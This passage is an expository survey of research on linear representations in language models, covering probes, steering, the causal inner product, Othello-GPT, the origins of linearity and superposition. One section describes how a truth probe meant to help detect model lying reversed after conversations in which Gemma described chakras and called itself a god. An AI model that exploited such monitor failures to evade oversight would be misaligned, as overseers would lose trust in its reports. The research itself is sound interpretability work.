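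None of the three claims about linear features needs an inner product, but much of the evidence for them does. Researchers often compare a probe's weights with a steering vector by taking their cosine, for example. Yao and colleagues therefore ask that a claim about representations come with a statement of which changes of coordinates should make no difference to it. (In mathematical terms, these changes form a group.) They consider three such groups:

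| Changes that should make no difference | Example | Quantities that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Doubling one coordinate | Rank, and the dimension of a subspace or of an intersection |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Doubling every coordinate | Also angles and cosines between displacements |
| Rotation and reflection, plus a shift | Rotating the space | Also distances and the lengths of displacements |

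A claim that holds under more changes of coordinates is stronger, but fewer quantities can support it. The group must include every change of coordinates that the architecture allows without affecting the model's outputs, which rules out claims about cosines between queries or keys. Cosines are better justified in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, because stretching one coordinate there would change the norm by which the model divides, while rotating the stream would not.

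Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that its angles and lengths are facts about it. But they say that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from these facts should check that they recur in other training runs. As far as they can tell, researchers rarely check this.

### The causal inner product

If the dot product has no special status, another inner product may suit language better. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because both changes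 can't be applied to a word at once.

Consider a model with these four words as its vocabulary and the following unembedding vectors:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (−1, 0) | roi (−1, 2) |
| Female | queen (1, −2) | reine (1, 0) |

Moving from male to female adds (2, −2) in both languages, and moving from English to French adds (0, 2) for both genders. Each concept therefore has a constant direction among the unembedding vectors, (1, −1) for gender and (0, 1) for language.

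These directions are readouts of the final activation. The softmax denominators cancel in a ratio of two probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logits. For the probability of "queen" divided by that of "king", this logarithm is the dot product of the activation with (2, −2).

To make the output female without affecting its language, we have to add a multiple of (1, 0) to the activation. Adding (1, 0) raises the logits of "queen" and "reine" by 1 and lowers those of "king" and "roi" by 1, so the balance between English and French stays the same. Adding the readout direction (1, −1) would change the logits of "queen", "reine", "king" and "roi" by 3, 1, −1 and −3, which favours female words but also favours English over French.

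The readouts (1, −1) and (0, 1) have a dot product of −1, so they are not orthogonal. They are orthogonal under the inner product xᵀMy if M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). This M also maps each readout to the matching displacement, taking (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1). Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that any such inner product maps readouts to displacements in this way, provided that each concept has enough others separable from it to form a basis. Researchers can then compute steering vectors from pairs of words alone, which helps because pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find.

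Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In the example, the covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and its inverse is M. The estimate assumes that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals almost nothing about a separable one. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They set each of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them.

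In tests on Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found that the differences between the vectors for matched words, such as "king" and "queen", were more parallel to the concept's direction than differences between random words. They found directions for gender, plurals and translation, among others, but not for the relation between a part and a whole. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definition to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal.

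They also reported that separable concepts were nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for ICLR 2025, argues that such orthogonality is trivial in high-dimensional spaces. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64. The inverse covariance matrix also removes correlations between coordinates, and after this step the post's random unembedding vectors showed the same geometry as trained ones.

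Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that training has organised the concepts in this way. The objection does not affect the finding about matched words, because Park and colleagues compared them with random pairs. But it does matter for later research that uses the same inner product, such as *When Language Representations Interact*, which studied 28 contrasts between languages in three models and found the language directions "largely separable". That result is informative only to the extent that the directions are more separable than random vectors would be.

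The theory also covers only the last layer, where a softmax turns dot products with the activation into probabilities. At earlier layers, nonlinear steps come between the activation and the softmax. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments have nevertheless tended to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

### The strong and weak hypotheses

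The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread after Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis without testing it, to justify a method such as steering.

In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the claim, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include a recurrent network that stored the positions of tokens in concentric layers and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

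Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version can't be falsified. If a feature isn't linear, a defender can say it was not one of the "some" features the hypothesis covers. Read literally, though, one good example is enough to make the weak hypothesis true, so the bigger problem is that it predicts nothing about the next feature. A result for one feature may not even apply to another with the same name. For example, one study of "gender" changed "king" to "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses.

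They solve this with the definition in the first section, which replaces the general hypothesis with specific claims, each about one feature at one place in one model on one set of inputs. For each claim, researchers should also state whether it is about the model forming a representation (a readout exists) or using it (the output depends on it).

These claims can be falsified, but even a small tolerance for a readout's error can be too loose if the feature is rare. If a feature is present in 1% of inputs, a readout that ignores the activation and always answers "no" is wrong only 1% of the time. With a tolerance of 2%, the definition would count this feature as linearly represented in any model. The error should therefore also be well below the lowest error achievable without the activation.

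### Exclusive-or and the Othello board

A linear probe may recover two variables but not their exclusive-or, so whether a representation looks linear can depend on the choice of feature. Researchers found an example in a model trained on the board game Othello.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves to predict legal next moves. The training data included no description of the board, but nonlinear probes could recover from the model's activations which squares were black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

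Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same eight-layer model to predict a different feature: whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Method | Earliest layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 37.0% | 37.0% |
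| Guessing the most common state of each square at each move | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. A disc's colour is therefore the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whether the move number is odd or even. A nonlinear probe can compute this exclusive-or from the two variables, as the two-neuron network in the first section did.

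The 75% accuracy is also consistent with this explanation. Averaged over a full game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed disc colours at random would therefore be right about 73% of the time.

Whether a feature is represented linearly also depends on the set of inputs. On odd-numbered moves, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so the linear readout for "mine" would also give the colour. Colour is therefore linearly represented on that half of the inputs but not on all of them.

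To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream at every layer to change the owner of a disc. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. A more complicated method based on the nonlinear probes averaged 0.12 errors. This is strong evidence that the model uses the directions. It is also slightly surprising, because adding the direction a probe uses to read one square could easily have changed others too.

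They also examined how the model represents which squares are empty. When a move has been played, the vectors that first-layer attention heads write had an average cosine of −0.86 with the probe direction for "empty". Only the sign of this cosine is independent of the coordinates, and its negative sign shows that playing a move on a square counts against that square being empty.

The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes got the legal moves right before the layer where probes could read the whole board. Editing this representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also has simpler methods for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal.

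A model can form a representation without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained Othello models of several sizes. The smallest, with one layer and one head, made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of larger models, but editing the activations showed that it did not use this information to choose moves, whereas a four-layer model did. This may be because only the unembedding follows the layer in a one-layer model, and working out legal moves from a board probably takes more than one matrix.

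### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's high accuracy can come from the probe itself rather than the model. In a space with d dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any set of up to d + 1 points, whatever their labels. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, a perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence about the model, and only accuracy on new examples is. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on 3.5 million games, far more than the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, and tested them on 1,000 held-out games.

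Held-out accuracy can mislead too if the same words appear in training and testing, because the probe can memorise a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a typical control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task is less convincing than one that scores 94% and 60%.

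A comparison with an untrained network shows whether training had anything to do with the result. In Othello-GPT it clearly did, since probes on an untrained network reached only 37% accuracy.

Neither comparison shows whether the probe reads the intended feature or something correlated with it. In an example from Park and colleagues, a model's French training text is mostly about men, so a probe for French could partly detect gender. In the earlier two-dimensional example, if the unrelated variable c always equals the feature a in the probe's training data, every activation is (2a, a), and many readouts recover a perfectly. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, favours the shortest of these, (0.4, 0.2). When c varies independently, this readout gives 0.4a + 0.6c, so it depends more on the unrelated variable than on the feature.

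A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the feature may be represented nonlinearly, as the colour of Othello discs was. Lee and colleagues cite a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes. But a more powerful probe is also more able to compute the answer itself from the information about the input text that the activations carry. Some researchers therefore report how complex a probe has to be, or how much data it needs, along with its accuracy.

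### A direction that changed its meaning during a conversation

A probe can pass all these checks and still fail on inputs unlike the ones used to test it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with probes for factual truth, which might help detect when a model is lying.

They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and made "yes" the correct answer to half of them. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question with each answer, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer token to tell true answers from false ones. Their main measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. A negative margin means the probe tends to score false answers as more factual than true ones.

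In Lampinen and colleagues' first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The margin on new questions turned negative within a few exchanges. The probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained new probes on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that only truth could predict the labels in both.

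They then replayed two written conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin on general questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct:

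| Questions | No earlier conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is clearer because the correct answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect to the replayed one. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also showed a somewhat weaker reversal, but the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

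Lampinen and colleagues think the model's role in the conversation is the most likely explanation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even though they also contained false statements. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers reversed much of the shift in the margin on chakras. It also lowered the margin on general questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of those correctly, so the probe's score and the model's answers don't always change together.

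The experiment shows that the probe's direction does not track truth in all contexts, even though it did on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. The model may still have distinguished true from false answers about chakras. The probe's direction was fixed, and a new probe trained on examples from the conversation might have found another direction that separated them.

The experiment covers only a few conversations, because each one needs its own questions. It also measures activations after the answer has been given, so it can't show whether the model uses this direction to produce an answer. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer. Adding it made Gemma output "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction made Gemma output "no" more often on questions about chakras, but after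 the consciousness conversation it still increased "yes" answers.

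## Why training might produce linear representations

Linear readouts work for many features, although a particular readout can fail in a new context. It isn't obvious why they work, since a transformer could in principle store the sentiment of a text, for example, in a nonlinear form that only an MLP layer can decode. Researchers have looked for the reason in the architecture, the training objective and the training data.

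### The parts that read through matrices

Later components read the residual stream through matrices, and each row of a matrix always reads along the same direction. Saurez and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They call a feature communicable if it takes the same value in at least two contexts and a linear readout can recover it through the unembedding or a head's OV circuit. If W is that matrix, h(c) the activation in context c, and f(c) the feature's value there, then there must be a vector φ such that

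φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context, where g turns the feature's values into numbers. (It has to give different values different numbers. Otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable.) The theorem is that the part of the activation relevant to a communicable feature lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

In the proof, Saurez and colleagues define w = Wᵀφ, so the readout is w · h(c). Two contexts with the same feature value give the same readout, so their activations can differ only by a vector perpendicular to w. They split each activation into a part that produces the readout and a remainder perpendicular to w. The subspace is the span of the parts that produce the readout.

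This argument comes close to assuming what it is supposed to explain. The proof assumes a linear readout and derives a fixed subspace for it. If an activation consists of two numbers x and y, their exclusive-or is not communicable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even though a two-neuron MLP can compute it from the same activation. We still need to explain why a model writes so many features in a form that a single matrix can read, instead of leaving them for its MLP layers to decode.

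The proof also treats the split as unique, but it is not. In the earlier example with activations (a + c, c), the readout (1, −1) recovers the feature a. The part that produces the readout could be (a, 0), which leaves (c, c), or (a/2, −a/2), which leaves (a/2 + c, a/2 + c). Both remainders are perpendicular to (1, −1). The theorem therefore guarantees a readout but does not identify which vector to add to change the feature.

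A second argument in the paper gives a reason for features to be linear. A model with 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions can't make all the token rows in its unembedding perpendicular to one another. Saurez and colleagues argue that the most efficient solution is to build the rows from shared directions, so that "dog" and "cat" both include a direction for mammals. They support this by comparing the efficiency of two arrangements, in fairly general terms. A shortage of dimensions does force the rows to overlap, but random rows would also overlap, without any shared meaning.

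### A model with a nonlinear output layer

Saurez and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. At the same time, they trained a linear probe on the activations the MLP received, without letting the probe influence the transformer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems and the probe about 20%.

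In a standard model this gap could hardly occur, because an unembedding with 95% accuracy is itself a linear readout with 95% accuracy. The experiment confirms that a model need not represent the answer linearly when nothing has to read it linearly. But with some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in the circular Fourier pattern known from other models of modular arithmetic, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. Something other than a linear output layer can therefore also lead to linear structure.

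They also use the theorem to predict that the activation for a word such as "France" gives the direction for the corresponding feature in any text. To test this, they compared the activation for each class name with the average activation for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". For most attention heads in Llama 3 8B, the name's activation was more similar to that of descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. (The paper's text gives a range of 89.6% to 98.6% of heads, which does not match the values for the individual datasets.) The table also shows how well the best single head classified the descriptions using only the directions of the class names.

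| Dataset | Heads aligned, Llama 3 8B | Best head, Llama 3 8B | Best head, GPT-2 small | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 97.6% | 84.2% | 25.4% | 16.7% |
| Countries | 91.5% | 83.0% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Cartoon characters | 86.0% | 54.5% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| Emotions | 89.6% | 52.4% | 17.4% | 16.7% |

The GPT-2 results are a problem for a purely architectural explanation. GPT-2 small has the same kinds of linear reader as Llama, yet its class names were poor guides to the descriptions on these datasets, although it did much better at telling languages apart (88%). For emotions, even its best head did little better than guessing, while the model's own probabilities for the class names picked the right emotion 49.8% of the time. The information therefore reached the output, but not along the directions the theory predicts. Something about a model's size or training must also matter.

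### Log-odds and the softmax

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the cause in next-token prediction. In their simplified picture of language, every token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal or not and female or not. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The model assigns a vector h(x) to each context x and a vector u(y) to each token y, and the probability of y is

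p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · u(y)) / Σ exp(h(x) · u(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This is also how a transformer produces its output, with h(x) as the normalised final activation and u(y) as the token's row in the unembedding.

Suppose the vocabulary is "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.15. In both pairs the female word is a third as likely as the male one, so female words are also a third as likely in total (0.25 against 0.75). The log-odds of the concept are therefore equal to the log-odds within either pair, which are a difference between two logits:

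ln [P(female | x) / P(male | x)] = ln [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = h(x) · (u(queen) − u(king))

The right-hand side is linear in the final activation. We could have used "woman" and "man" instead, so u(woman) − u(man) has the same dot product with h(x) as the first pair's difference. If this is true in enough contexts for their activations to span the whole space, the two differences must be equal. This equality is the pattern behind word analogies.

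The derivation assumes that every word has a counterpart that differs only in gender, that no probability is zero, and that in any given context the odds are the same for every pair. The third assumption easily fails. For example, if the male and female words have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 in one pair and 0.20 and 0.40 in another, the two genders are equally likely overall, but the odds of the female word are 1/3 in the first pair and 2 in the second. When the odds differ between pairs, the log-odds of gender are the logarithm of a ratio between two sums of exponentials, which is not linear in general.

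Jiang and colleagues prove their theorem under the stricter condition that the odds are also the same in every context that leaves the concept open. This condition holds if all the concepts are independent of one another, but they accept that it is too strict for real language. The theorem does not cover contexts that settle the concept, because the log-odds there are infinite.

### What gradient descent adds

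A different argument starts from contexts that settle a concept. When the context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, for example, "king" should have a probability of zero. A softmax can't output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits of "queen" and "king" further apart.

Let u(queen) − u(king) be (a, b), and suppose the activation is (1, 1) in a context that settles the gender as female and (−1, 1) in one that settles it as male. The odds of the wrong word are e^(−a−b) in the female context and e^(−a+b) in the male one. Jiang and colleagues analyse a loss that adds up such terms, here

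e^(−a) · (e^b + e^(−b))

Gradient descent on this loss increases a without limit, while b shrinks towards zero. The difference between "queen" and "king" therefore ends up pointing along (1, 0), whatever its initial direction. The same loss applies to the difference between "woman" and "man", so it ends up pointing the same way, although nothing in the training compares the two pairs.

This is an example of a known result that gradient descent on such a loss converges to the direction that separates two classes by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues use it to prove that all the word differences for a concept become parallel when the context vectors are fixed. If training also changes the context vectors, and the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two contexts also becomes parallel to the word differences.

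The proofs cover only a small part of language modelling. They assume two contexts, each of which fixes the value of one concept and no others, and training that continues forever. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part has a large influence on the directions, because probabilities near zero require the largest differences between logits. The proofs also give every context its own vector, which training can change freely, whereas a transformer computes all its activations with shared weights.

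In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the word differences for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. This is good evidence that linear structure can form without the strict condition on the odds, at least in the simplified language of the simulations. The evidence from Llama 2 7B is weaker. That test compared the average difference between the activations for French and Spanish versions of the same sentences with word differences for 27 concepts. The matching concepts tended to align best, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This alignment fits the theory but doesn't show that gradient descent caused it.

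Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear representations do not depend on the choice of architecture. Saurez and colleagues replace the linear output layer with an MLP in a modular-division experiment, which they present as a test of whether architecture or Jiang and colleagues' account explains linear representations. But both explanations assume a linear output layer, which is already part of the softmax formula above, so the result can't favour either. Neither explanation predicts the linear structure that still developed with some seeds.

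### Words that appear in similar company

The condition on the odds concerns the text as much as the model, and research on word vectors had arrived at a similar one earlier. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) builds on the finding that popular word-vector models implicitly factorise a table of co-occurrence statistics. The usual statistic is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Suppose the dot product of any two word vectors equals their PMI, and suppose that for every word χ in the vocabulary

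p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) = p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

where p(χ | king) is the probability of finding χ near "king". Taking logarithms, the vector for χ has the same dot product with king − queen as with man − woman. If the word vectors span the space, the two differences are equal.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) suggest why text might satisfy this condition in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They describe each word by a list of binary attributes and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. The ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each word vector is an affine function of the word's attributes, and changing one attribute always adds the same vector. The theory predicts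 that analogies work less well for vectors built from the same ratios without the logarithm, and Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia text.

Their theory also explains the earlier finding that analogies survive even when researchers remove every instance of the relevant pairs, such as "king" near "queen", from the text. This makes sense if the vector for "king" depends on how often the word appears near every other word in the vocabulary. The choice of training method seems to matter less. According to *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023), co-occurrence statistics account for most of the parallel structure in any model that pulls the vectors of co-occurring words together and pushes others apart.

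Linearity in transformer language models correlates with the amount of relevant training text, as it does in much simpler word-vector models. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted linear relational embeddings, the affine maps of Hernandez and colleagues, to about two dozen factual relations. They measured how often an edit based on the map changed the model's answer for one subject to the answer for another. They also counted how often a subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris", appeared together in the training data.

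The success of the edits correlated with these counts at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues also examined checkpoints of the OLMo models from between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training. Relations above these thresholds had good maps even at the earliest checkpoint, so the number of appearances seems to matter more than how long the model has trained.

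A model can get rare facts right without representing them linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when its prompt included five examples, but edits that assumed a linear representation worked for only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would require retraining models on altered data. Common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, many common relations concern countries, and Hernandez and colleagues suspected that relations with too many possible answers are hard to encode linearly. The model also recalls facts better when they appear more often in its training data, and in the final OLMo-7B model the success rate of the edits was on average within 11 percentage points of the model's accuracy, so it is difficult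 to separate learning a fact from learning it in linear form.

The word-vector theory does not settle the matter either, because it depends on how words co-occur with the whole vocabulary, and analogies still work without the pairs that Merullo and colleagues count. Frequent pairs may only indicate that the text contains plenty of information about both words. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, though pair counts are a poor measure of how often a text expresses such a relation.

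### The middle layers

Jiang and colleagues' proofs, like Park and colleagues' theory of the causal inner product, cover only the last layer, but experiments usually give clearer results earlier in the model. In studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and steering for sentiment and political views worked best in the middle layers and got worse towards the end. In a 28-layer model, layer 15 was the best place to read or change traits such as sycophancy and refusal. Lee and colleagues also note that researchers have most often found clearly nonlinear representations in the last layer, where the theory should work best.

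A middle layer has attention and MLP layers between it and the softmax, so it resembles the modular-division model with an MLP as its output layer. In that model, linear structure was possible but not guaranteed. The architectural argument applies to middle layers because OV circuits read them linearly, but MLP layers and QK circuits read them too. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used for QK routing may not have the same fixed subspaces.

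The final activation only has to determine the next token, so the last layers could replace a general feature such as sentiment with its effects on particular words. This might explain the decline towards the end, but not why the feature was linear in the middle layers.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory of hidden layers, starting with networks that have no activation functions and learn by minimising squared error. Their inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They measure the cosine between the vector from circle to square for red objects and the same vector for blue ones, which is 1 if changing the shape always moves the activation in the same direction. In a two-layer network, the cosine at the end of training is

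(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ measures how strongly the inputs encode the exclusive-or of shape and colour, relative to shape itself, and ν_y measures the same for the training targets. If the targets label shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the cosine is 1. If each of the four combinations has its own unrelated label, ν_y is 1, and inputs with νₓ = 0.25 lead to a cosine of 1/3, down from 0.6 in the inputs. So training can also make a concept less linear than it was in the data, which may partly explain why some features have a constant direction and others do not.

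In this theory, alignment improves with depth, and activation functions weaken it. Yang and colleagues found signs of this weakening in Gemma 4 and in the image model DINOv3, where removing nonlinear steps improved alignment and helped linear probes generalise. Neither effect explains a peak in the middle of a transformer, because the later layers add depth and the earlier ones also contain activation functions.

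## How a space can hold more features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs far more features than that. The MLP neurons that write to the residual stream far outnumber its dimensions, and training text mentions an enormous number of things, most of them rarely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that language models contain information about several of its authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens.

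In superposition, a model stores more features than its space has dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. This works as long as only a few of the features are active at once.

### Three features in a plane

In a plane, three features can have directions of length one at 120° to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and we read each feature by taking the activation's dot product with that feature's direction.

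| Active features | Activation | Readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Interference is the effect of one feature on another's readout. When one feature is active, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, the readouts for those two features are positive but at half their proper strength. When all three are equally active, the activation is the same as when none are, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

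If three features share a plane and each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03% of inputs. The plane can therefore represent all three with very few errors.

### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

In spaces with many dimensions, directions can overlap much less than in the triangle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, includes a standard calculation of how many directions fit. If m vectors have d entries each, and every entry is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, the probability that some pair has a cosine larger than μ in magnitude is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). This bound is below 1 when m is less than e^(dμ²/4), so for any such m there must exist m directions whose pairwise cosines are all at most μ in magnitude.

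For d = 4,096 and a tolerance of μ = 0.1, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions, or seven per dimension. A tolerance of 0.2 raises the number to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling d squares the guaranteed number. But the formula is loose for small tolerances. At μ = 0.05 it guarantees only 12 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist.

Small overlaps between pairs of features can add up. If 50 other features are active, each with a cosine of 0.2 to the feature we want to read, the interference could reach 10, compared with a signal of 1. Overlaps between random directions are usually much smaller and partly cancel, so the typical interference from 50 random directions in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.11.

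### Toy models of superposition

The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with small networks whose features they chose themselves. Each input is a list x of m feature strengths. A strength is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as

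x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction of one feature, and the network uses it both to write the feature and to read it. The loss is Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network gives perpendicular directions to the d most important features and ignores the rest. The loss in that case behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

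The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. A linear network never does better by representing more than d features. ReLU changes this because negative interference adds no loss when only one feature is active. A negative bias b can also remove small positive interference. This weakens the signal, but the network can compensate with longer feature vectors.

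A network with two dimensions and five features of decreasing importance shows the effect of sparsity. When the features are always active, the network represents only the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity it represents four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represents all five, arranged in a pentagon.

The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. Suppose that two yes-or-no features share one dimension, that each is active with probability p, and that their importances are 1 and I. There are three natural solutions:

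| Directions of the two features | Error occurs when | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (ignore the second) | The second is active | pI |
| 0 and 1 (ignore the first) | The first is active | p |
| 1 and −1 (superposition) | Both are active | p²(1 + I) |

If the features are equally important, superposition has the lowest loss when p is below 1/2. If the second feature has an importance of 0.1, p must be below about 0.09. At the threshold, the length of the second feature's vector in the best solution jumps from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found similar sharp boundaries in trained networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later calculation by Tom McGrath, who found another solution for dense features, in which both features point in nearly the same direction.

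*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found the same all-or-nothing pattern in toy models with 1,000 features. Most feature vectors had a length near 0 or 1, and frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition.

When all features are equally important, they form regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

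Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one. In the triangle, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features fill two dimensions. The trained networks' values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted). Different shapes lay in perpendicular subspaces, which prevents features in one from interfering with those in another.

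These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere. But Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly specific to this toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a model with a different loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features rather than many small shapes.

### Storing features and reading them with one matrix

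When two features share one dimension, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, the activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. Both features are therefore represented linearly, but no linear readout can recover them well. If each is active on 1% of inputs, ReLU readouts explain about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout explains only half. Shi and colleagues show that this limit on linear readouts holds however rare the features are.

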